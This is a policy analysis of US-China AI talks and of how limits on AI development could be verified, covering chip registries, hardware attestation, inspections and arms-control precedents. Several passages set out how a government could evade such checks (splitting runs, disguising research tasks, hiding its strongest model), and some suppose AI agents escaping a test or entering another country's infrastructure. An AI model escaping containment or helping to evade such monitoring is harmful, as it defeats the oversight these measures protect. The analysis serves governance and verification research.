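Xi's visit to Washington later that month led to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China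 AI hotline* reports. The difference is harmless while the two sides are only talking, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" might cover all AI or only systems that surpass people.

Trump ruled out a slowdown as soon as the visit ended, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." This is a problem for verification as well as for slowing development, because a country that wants to inspect Chinese data centres will probably have to open some of its own to inspection.

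### What Trump's November visit produced

Before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans for the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). His remarks were friendlier to regulation than anything he had said in September, though he also rejected rules that would destroy "trillions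 of dollars of value".

The military agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on weapons. Bessent described the agreement both as requiring human involvement in "any" military decision and as barring AI from acting alone in "major military actions". An air defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably not the second. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation in advance.

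TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how either could, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. The agreement may still be useful as an instruction each president can give his own armed forces.

The AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government seems to have published results by early December. Trump and Xi were to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

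The talks have at least survived new restrictions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In May, Anthropic had complained about this gap in the export controls. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump at the airport, and the two promised more cooperation on AI.

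### Warnings, shared methods and limits

A promise to report incidents requires the least of either side, because one government can tell the other that agents have escaped, which computers they are using and how to block them without explaining how the developer trained the model. But InfoCom reported that after the September summit the channel still had no starting date, and the governments had not said which incidents it would cover or what information they would share. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

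The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a harder problem. If AI agents got into one country's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how the other country could show that it had not attacked on purpose. A government that had done so might also blame a rogue agent. A warning would therefore be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything and included logs that the victim could compare with its own.

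The duty to report would be hardest to evade when an incident crossed a border. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents whose radiation might reach other countries. Instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The victims of an AI attack may also notice the attack without being told. But if AI agents break out of a test and attack only their own developer's systems, other countries may never find out, so a rule on such incidents would depend on honest reporting or on people inside the company disclosing them.

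The channel also has to stay open in a crisis. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the United States and China agreed to restore it, but they have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Direct contact between cybersecurity agencies might be less exposed to politics, because they could exchange technical warnings without involving ministers.

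Sharing safety methods requires almost no verification, because the recipient can try a method and see whether it works. Deciding what to share is harder. A better test for deception reveals little sensitive information, but each government would worry that a better training technique might help its rival build more capable models.

Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that US–China AI talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from sharing methods to setting rules, though not to slowing development. Each side could check much of the other's compliance by repeating the tests on released models, using something like AVERI's secure method for closed ones. But a rule about releases would not cover models that companies use only internally.

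Limits on development are much harder, because a country that secretly broke one might gain a large advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the two governments use the present dialogue more modestly, to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. They could do this technical work before either had decided whether it wanted a limit.

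### How large a forbidden training run would be

Compute is the most promising thing to limit because large training runs need a lot of equipment. Suppose an agreement banned runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, and one country secretly attempted a run of that size in 100 days. The figures here are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates from a study of verification.

A modern AI chip might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, after allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so:

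chips needed = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 145,000

The run would draw roughly 200 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers, networking and cooling. Few buildings other than large factories use that much, and an intelligence agency would have a good chance of finding one that did.

But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and so does the amount of equipment. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, the same capability needs only a ninth as much compute after two years.

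| Years later | Training compute for the same capability | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 48,000 | 67 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,400 | 7 MW |

After three years, the run would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. Better chips would shrink it further, and a country willing to wait 300 days instead of 100 would need only a third as many chips at any one time.

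The table may make cheating look too easy. Some efficiency gains might work only in very large runs, and a secret project could not always use improvements that companies had kept to themselves. But a fixed limit on compute would become less effective every year. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually, and each cut would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection. That is a good reason to design verification around smaller sites from the beginning.

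### What each method can detect

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the time it was made until it was destroyed. Inspectors could then choose chips at random and ask to see them. Suppose a country had registered 5 million chips and diverted 145,000 of them to a secret site. About 3% would be missing, and a random check of 100 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the secret site needed only 5,400 chips, the same check would have about a 10% chance, and inspectors would have to ask for around 2,800 chips to reach 95%.

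The registry would miss the chips that Huawei makes, because no American company or agency records them. Inspectors would therefore also have to count the chips that leave Chinese factories. Only a few of those factories can make advanced chips, but Beijing guards them closely.

Chips can also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply travel there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was in Shanghai. The method does not show what the chip is doing, and disconnecting the chip stops it from replying.

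Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment and substations without the country's permission, and infrared images can show waste heat. Epoch AI already uses satellite pictures and public permits to estimate the power of large data centres. A new 200-megawatt site would be hard to hide for long, though one inside an industrial complex or underground would be harder to recognise. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

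Electricity records could help at a single site but not across a whole country. The run in the example would consume about 0.5 terawatt-hours over 100 days, while China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year. A country could also split the run among several smaller sites connected by fast links. This would make training less efficient, but a government trying to avoid detection might accept the loss.

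Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, compare them with the registry and see how they are connected. The connections matter because a large training run requires thousands of chips to exchange data continually at high speed. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described chips that could communicate quickly within a fixed group but only slowly with anything outside it. Customers could run models on such a group, but a developer would struggle to train a very large model across many groups. Inspectors would mostly have to check hardware rather than code. The method would weaken as developers learned to train models over slower connections.

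Like the embedded evaluators at Anthropic, the inspectors would see things that their hosts wanted to keep secret. The problem is worse between governments, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, sometimes correctly. Inspections also cover only the sites that inspectors know about. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons partly at undeclared sites while inspectors regularly visited its declared ones, and the world learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

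Hardware attestation could reveal more about what the chips are doing. Some commercial AI chips can already produce a signed report of the software and settings they are running, but verifying a treaty would require more. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 in which chips would occasionally store a record of the model's weights during training. The developer would later hand over a training history that matched those records. An inspector could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a trusted computer and check whether the results agreed with the history. If the developer had claimed that a forbidden run was a series of small experiments, they would not agree.

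The records would have to account for nearly all of the chips' working time, or the developer could do the forbidden work during the unrecorded time. The method also relies on a chip that its owner cannot alter. A government with a specialised laboratory might be able to extract a chip's secret key, even if a company lacked the skill.

Each side also has to trust whoever made the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them. At the time, American legislators were proposing location checks for exported chips. A feature that Washington sees as proof of compliance may therefore look to Beijing like a way to spy on Chinese computers or turn them off.

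*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device that inspectors could attach separately, and three methods that rely on people, such as programmes for whistleblowers. One kind of device would record data passing through the network, and the other would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Since these devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, both countries could examine the design and perhaps build them together. A government trying to cheat would then have to defeat several methods at once, though it might find ways to do so if it controlled the whole site.

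Whistleblowers can reveal a site or a purpose that no instrument would find. A large training run involves many engineers and technicians, and a government cannot be sure that all of them will keep quiet. But it can choose loyal staff, divide the work so that few people understand it, and threaten those who talk. Relying on whistleblowers would be especially difficult in China, where an employee who told a foreign inspector about a secret AI project could expect to be treated as a spy.

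The history of biological weapons suggests how slow this method can be. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret programme. Western governments learned much of the truth from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, 17 years after the treaty. That delay is much longer than the one or two years Amodei hopes pacing will gain.

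### Checking a limit on recursive self-improvement

Amodei's speed limit, which includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build later ones, would be much harder to check than a limit on compute. It requires observing why somebody is using a model, rather than how much work a group of chips does.

During the wait, forbidden research would use the same model and chips as permitted customer work or safety research. Satellite images, power readings and inspectors' server counts would look nearly the same whether an agent was fixing a bug for a bank or fixing one in the developer's training program.

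The forbidden work could also require few chips. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 20 agents at a time. Running 1,000 agents as AI researchers would then take 50 servers, or 400 chips, drawing about 0.6 megawatts. That is roughly 0.3% of the chips in the training example. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips, so those methods could fail to detect a group this small. The agents' experiments would need more computing power, but the developer could say that human researchers or older models had designed those experiments.

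A researcher could also ask the new model how to make training more efficient and remember the answer, and no later inspection of the hardware would reveal where the idea came from. For open-weight models, which matter especially in China, an effective waiting period would also have to delay their release.

The best evidence would be the records of what people asked the model to do. Inspectors could not read all of them, because they would contain customers' private information and the developer's secrets. Instead, the records could be placed in a secure computer and analyzed by a program that both governments had approved. The program would classify each task and report only how many looked like forbidden research. But a developer could disguise the tasks, move them to machines that kept no records, or describe capability research as safety research.

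IFP proposes a form of pacing that might be easier to check. Once automated research passed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing power from the riskiest research to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. An agreement could cap the share of a company's chips available for internal research. Inspectors might estimate that share from the amount of traffic going to outside customers. A company could set up false customers to evade the cap, but doing so on a large scale would leave traces. The cap would still be crude, because it would count 400 chips doing the most important research as less than 4,000 doing something trivial.

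A capability threshold falls between the two kinds of limit. Inspectors could measure capability by testing the model, and secure testing might let them do so without seeing the weights. But a government could present a weaker model and hide its strongest one, so even a good test would have to be combined with checks on chips and training runs.

### The comparison with arms control

The comparison with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which Amodei mentions as a precedent, is strongest for warnings about incidents. Through those talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, eight months before they agreed to limit any missiles. Neither had to trust the other's intentions, since both would suffer if one mistook an accident for an attack. The new AI channel has the same purpose.

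SALT is a less encouraging precedent for limits. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, partly because satellites could count them. A silo takes a long time to build, stays in one place and has no civilian use. AI chips are small, millions of businesses depend on them, and the same chip can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model. A large data centre is about as visible as a missile base, but seeing the building doesn't reveal what its chips are being used for.

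SALT also limited launchers but not warheads, and the number of launchers later mattered less. The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which could carry three. Both countries went on adding warheads while respecting the freeze on launchers. A fixed limit on training compute would have the same flaw, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models with the same compute.

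The missile negotiators also had more time. They took two and a half years to reach the first SALT agreement. If AI efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about one-sixteenth over that period, and a limit discussed at the start of AI talks would be badly out of date by the end. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted regular inspections of each other's missile sites only in 1987, fifteen years after SALT. An AI agreement that went beyond counting large data centres would need similar inspections almost immediately.

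Cheating could also be more rewarding than under SALT. Ten secret missiles change little when each side has more than a thousand, but a single secret training run might produce a model far better at cyberattacks or at building its own successor. Inspectors would have to discover the run during the 100 days or soon afterwards, before the country had gained much from the model. A country that left the agreement openly could start a large run the next day on chips it already had, while a country that left SALT would first have had to build more missiles.

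These differences don't make an agreement impossible, but they make SALT a poor guide to how easily one could be checked. SALT's permanent commission is still worth copying, because it let each government raise suspicions privately and hear the other's explanation. An unusual data centre could have an innocent purpose, and officials who already meet to discuss such concerns are less likely to assume the worst. The present AI dialogue could grow into a similar body, though so far it has met too rarely.

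### Which methods are ready now

Governments could check some rules with methods they already have. The table compares the main possibilities as they stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Methods available now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Victims' records and ordinary intelligence | An agreed definition, and a way to show that an attack was accidental |
| Test models before release | Repeating the tests on open-weight models. Secure tests of closed ones on a small scale | Access to models that developers use only internally |
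| Stay below a large compute limit | Satellite images, estimates of power use and some sales records | A full registry, and proof of what the chips are doing |
| Stay below a capability threshold | Tests of models that a developer agrees to provide | Proof that the developer has provided its strongest model |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Company records and interviews, where inspectors have access | A trusted way to classify tasks without reading private data |

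In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could verify several useful kinds of agreement if they prepared in advance. Baker and colleagues also expect verification to become possible, but they warn that researchers have yet to build many of the necessary technologies or test them against determined attackers. Most of the remaining work seems to be engineering rather than fundamental science, but a security device that works in a demonstration may fail against a foreign intelligence service with years to study it.

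IFP recommends that CAISI and the industry form a consortium to develop prototypes, provide hardware for testing them and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends prize competitions and new government research programmes. Since even one verifiable data centre is still a proposal, a treaty that required hundreds of them would be premature.

The United States can do part of this work without China's agreement. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute abroad and that the Commerce Department track where American chips go. These measures would make a secret training run riskier even if Beijing refused all inspections. China could monitor American data centres in much the same way, probably more easily, because American companies publish a good deal about where they are building and how much power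 they will use.

Other methods need China and the United States to work together from the start, because neither government is likely to accept a monitoring device that the other designed alone. Each could build a few devices, exchange them, and have its own experts try to break the ones it receives. The tests could use older chips and a small model that contains no secrets. They would cost very little compared with a large training run, and neither country would have to slow its AI development while the experts worked.

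## Whether the order of the steps matters

Amodei says the steps in his plan need not come in strict order. American and Chinese experts could start trying to break each other's monitoring devices, which is part of his last step, long before their governments agreed to limit anything. Other people who want much the same things (checks on developers, common rules, control over chips, and an agreement with China) order them differently because they disagree about which must exist before the next can work.

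### Four other ways to order the steps

In its response to the employees' July letter, IFP says the US government should prepare now and slow AI research only if the automation of that research passes a danger threshold. None of its 23 recommendations is to slow research now. IFP puts information first, because nobody can set a threshold, or tell that a company has crossed it, without knowing how much of the research AI is doing. The government also has to be able to judge that information, so IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year.

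IFP's other condition is verification technology. The US government could already enforce a limit at home by threatening legal action, but IFP thinks a reliable international agreement would today require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Pacing might then become "a euphemism for pausing". IFP says that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. In the meantime, it wants the United States to talk to China, and national AI institutes to work with each other and with their Chinese counterparts.

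In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their IFP report, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They therefore chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never arrived. But their order of steps works only if the preparation finishes before AI research passes the threshold, which nobody can guarantee.

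An older plan starts with national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the leading AI states regulate their own developers and help other countries build similar agencies. Once enough governments agreed on minimum standards, they would found an International AI Organization to certify countries, not companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Adopting these bans would later become a condition of certification, so governments would no longer need a new political decision to punish each offender. National regulators would do the inspecting, so leading developers would not have to admit foreign officials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes that only countries with certified regulation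 be allowed to import advanced chips.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a single package in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members. The commitments support each other, since the benefits compensate countries for the restrictions, and the chip controls stop outsiders from undercutting both. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because together they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. But O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive benefits to help write the terms from the start. They might choose subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. The package would have to be generous without letting a country collect the chips and then leave.

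In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the United States and China the first members of the governing council and expect nearly everyone else to follow. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, far less than today's leading models use. It would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, to be in a monitored facility. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

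Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the pause would last perhaps a couple of years. On these figures, an agreement among democracies would add almost no time to an American pause, because the closest developer behind the American companies is Chinese.

They also sketch a gradual route to their treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two presidents would begin with a declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure channels, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow. The governments would negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance only after these steps. The incident channel and dialogue agreed in the autumn of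 2026 match early steps on this route, but the two governments have not promised each other disclosures or notices.

| Plan | Who starts | What has to come first | What that makes possible | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | One company, then democracies | Evaluators inside developers, and a wider American lead | Common limits, then bargaining with Beijing | Last, apart from narrow early agreements |
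| IFP | The US government | Information on automated research, and verification technology | A slowdown if research passes a threshold | Talks now |
| Trager and colleagues | States with leading AI industries | National regulators and agreed minimum standards | Certification backed by trade bans | Open to it if its regulation qualifies |
| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies | Joint control of the chip supply | Regulation, shared benefits and chip controls together | Undecided |
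| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Serious concern about superintelligence in both governments | A worldwide halt | First |

### What a start at home can supply

Trying rules at home before putting them in a treaty makes their faults easier to fix. Amodei's speed limit depends on distinguishing research that improves models from research that makes them safer. A year of trying this inside American companies would show how often evaluators disagree. Every party would have to agree to fix the same fault in a treaty.

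Restraint at home is also evidence of good faith, because a government that doesn't limit its own companies is in a weak position to ask for limits elsewhere. But the evidence only helps if the other side believes it. Beijing has little reason to trust METR's account of what Anthropic does, so evaluators who satisfy American readers may not convince a Chinese negotiator.

The first step, regulation at home, may not happen. In 2023 Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI countries would soon license developers, or do something close to it. Three years later the United States has a few state laws and a voluntary accord. Any plan that requires American regulation first has to wait for Congress to act.

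The second condition, agreement on minimum standards, is partly in place. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the European Union and South Korea, set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself.

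A certifying body could accept much of this variety. Trager and colleagues would let each government choose its own methods, and the certifier would probably judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. But the certifier could hardly confirm that every country supervises its frontier models if the countries disagree about which models count as frontier models.

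### Pressure on countries outside

Trager and O'Keefe both want to penalize countries that stay out. The best evidence that this can work is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1990 its parties stopped importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main such chemicals, from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped exporting to them. A country outside the treaty could be exempted from the ban if it proved it was meeting the limits, much as a certified country would be under Trager's plan.

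China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries with the cost. It had $160 million for its first three years and would get up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, and the world has since stopped making almost all the chemicals the treaty first covered.

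This supports O'Keefe's idea of a package. Pressure and payment were both in place by the time China joined, so it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone. CFCs also resemble advanced chips in that a small number of companies made most of them.

But unlike the Montreal Protocol, which lifted its trade ban for countries that joined, an AI agreement might leave the chip controls in place even after China signed. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating. Even Trager and colleagues think certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying sensitive technology. If Beijing expects to be denied American chips whether or not it signs, the controls give it no reason to sign.

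A country that kept making CFCs gained cheap refrigerators, while one that kept training stronger models might gain a military advantage. CFCs are also easier to stop at a border. Customs officers can test the contents of a canister, but they can't tell whether a Chinese open-weight model helped write the software in a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

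Pressure also works only if the country applying it keeps its terms steady. In one of its last acts, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would scrap it. A government that had changed its laws to qualify for a better group would have wasted the effort.

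The leverage may also shrink. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that if China built its own chip industry, his club would be much weaker without China in it. This gives anyone who wants to trade chips for limits a reason to make the offer early, but Amodei expects the best bargaining position to take three to five years to build.

### Who has to be inside at the beginning

The Partial Test Ban Treaty seems at first to show the risk of writing rules without China. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves and signed it in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China called it a fraud that protected the three powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere 14 months later. France also refused to sign. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China continued until 1980.

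Yet the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because the two countries responsible for most of it both signed. China was a latecomer to nuclear weapons in 1963, but it is the second leading developer of AI, which puts it closer to the Soviet Union's position at that time. An AI agreement among democracies would be more like a test ban between the United States and Britain, without the Soviet Union.

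China's refusal is also weak evidence that countries reject rules because others wrote them, since China wanted a bomb and could not easily develop one without tests. It signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996 after taking part in the negotiations, but by then it had also finished its own testing.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also included the main rival, the Soviet Union, from the start. Its seven original members, all exporters of nuclear technology, first met in 1975, a year after India tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. China stayed outside until 2004 while helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. After joining, it built more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an earlier deal covered them. The group decides by consensus, so joining also gave China a veto, which it has used to keep India out.

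Like the chip controls, the group's rules cover equipment that has peaceful uses. But China joined the group as an exporter with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, whereas China is the main target of the chip controls. O'Keefe makes a closer comparison when he says his club might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. COCOM lasted more than 40 years, and Moscow never joined. Russia helped found its successor in 1996, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

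The Basel banking standards are a better precedent for starting among allies. Central bankers from the leading Western economies and Japan created a committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad. For years its members could not agree on how much capital a bank should hold against losses. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a rule, and other countries feared that the two would impose it on foreign banks in New York and London. Eighteen months later the whole committee agreed on a standard, and Japan had won a concession on how its banks could count the shares they owned. China issued rules based on the standard in 2004, five years before it joined the committee.

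A country will sometimes adopt rules that others wrote, as China did with the Basel standards for bank capital. Its large banks were preparing to sell shares to foreign investors, who cared about capital. An AI developer has less to gain from obeying a foreign limit on its pace, because customers pay for what a model can do. They may ask whether it passed a security test, but few will ask whether its developer observed a waiting period. Basel is therefore a better guide to whether countries would adopt common tests than to whether they would accept a slowdown. Adopting a standard also doesn't make it adequate, since several banks that failed or needed rescue in 2008 had reported more capital than the minimum.

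| Agreement | Who began it | Main rival inside early? | When China joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, 1963 | Yes | Never |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Seven exporters, 1975 | Yes | 2004, after 29 years |
| Basel capital standard | Leading Western economies and Japan, 1988 | No | Similar rules in 2004, after 16 years, and a committee seat in 2009 |
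| Montreal Protocol | Producers and users of CFCs, 1987 | Yes, the Soviet Union signed within months | 1991, after four years |

In the three cases that dealt with a physical danger, the West's main rival at the time took part from the beginning or almost from the beginning. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but these three favour including China early when setting limits on dangerous AI. Allies could reasonably start on tests and reporting without China.

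### Stopping halfway and running out of time

An early step can satisfy people enough that they stop pressing for the next one. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing it than before. The public lost interest once there was less fallout to worry about. A ban on all nuclear tests took until 1996 to negotiate and has still not entered into force. Independent evaluators and a signed accord on AI could likewise reassure voters before anyone has the power to stop a dangerous model.

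The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, became stricter over time. In 1987 it required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but it also required regular scientific reviews. By 1992 the parties had agreed that developed countries would end production almost completely by 1996. Good substitutes made this easier, but the reviews gave governments a scheduled occasion to tighten the rules. An AI rule could include a similar provision for tightening it. Amodei's agency, for example, could lengthen the waiting period, while the White House Accord only leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law.

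None of the precedents moved as fast as AI might require. Even the quickest took four years to bring China in, and Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two. Scher and colleagues give two reasons why a late agreement would be harder. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control the use of chips for running models as well as for training them. Chips will also be more widespread and more powerful.

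Their 16-chip limit shows how quickly this could happen. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip (16 ÷ 27) after three years to provide the same protection. At the tenfold yearly gain that IFP considers possible, it would have to fall below two chips after one year. Inspectors could not monitor every machine that small, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than anything Amodei proposes.

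This is a good reason to start talking to China about limits early, but not a reason to do only that. Negotiations could easily take the same year or two and fail, and American developers would have faced no new rules in the meantime.

### What has to wait for what

A binding limit on development in both the United States and China has the most preconditions. The two governments need to agree on what the limit covers, and each needs legal power over its own developers and a way to check that the other is complying. The United States still has no law designed to provide that legal power. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, while a president can set up an incident channel without a Senate vote.

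What an AI agreement limits may depend on what each side can verify. IFP cites Project Vela, an American programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests, as a model for government research on AI verification. Vela began in 1959, four years before the test ban treaty. That treaty banned the kinds of test that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. AI negotiators would probably reach a similar result, limiting large training runs but not how companies use a new model, unless someone first works out how to verify that use.

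The United States needs evaluators or government inspectors in place before it introduces a waiting period, because nobody else could tell whether a company was observing it. It doesn't need an agreement with China first, and according to ChinaTalk, the American lead could survive a domestic slowdown. It also doesn't need to wait for common standards among democracies before passing a law, since other democracies could recognise or copy that law later.

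Trade pressure requires a written rule that an outside country can meet, and members willing to lift the restriction once it does. Chip controls meant only to protect the American lead require neither, so they can stay in place from the start. But the United States can't promise China chips in return for accepting limits and also withhold them permanently, so it will eventually have to choose.

Most of the other work can go on at the same time. While Congress argues about a law, evaluators can work inside companies and national institutes can compare their tests. American and Chinese officials can define an incident, exchange safety methods and try out monitoring devices. Some of this work would improve the rest. For instance, if the two governments agreed on a definition of an incident that included attacks by unreleased models, American lawmakers could use it too.

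The remaining question is whether the US should widen its lead before discussing limits with China. IFP's conditional approach partly avoids that choice. The two governments could draft a limit now that would take effect only when AI research passed a threshold both could measure. China would help write the rule, and American companies would give up nothing before the threshold. Beijing might still refuse a rule that kept it in second place, and the limit would be useless if research passed the threshold before anyone could check compliance. Verification research is therefore the most urgent part of Amodei's third step.
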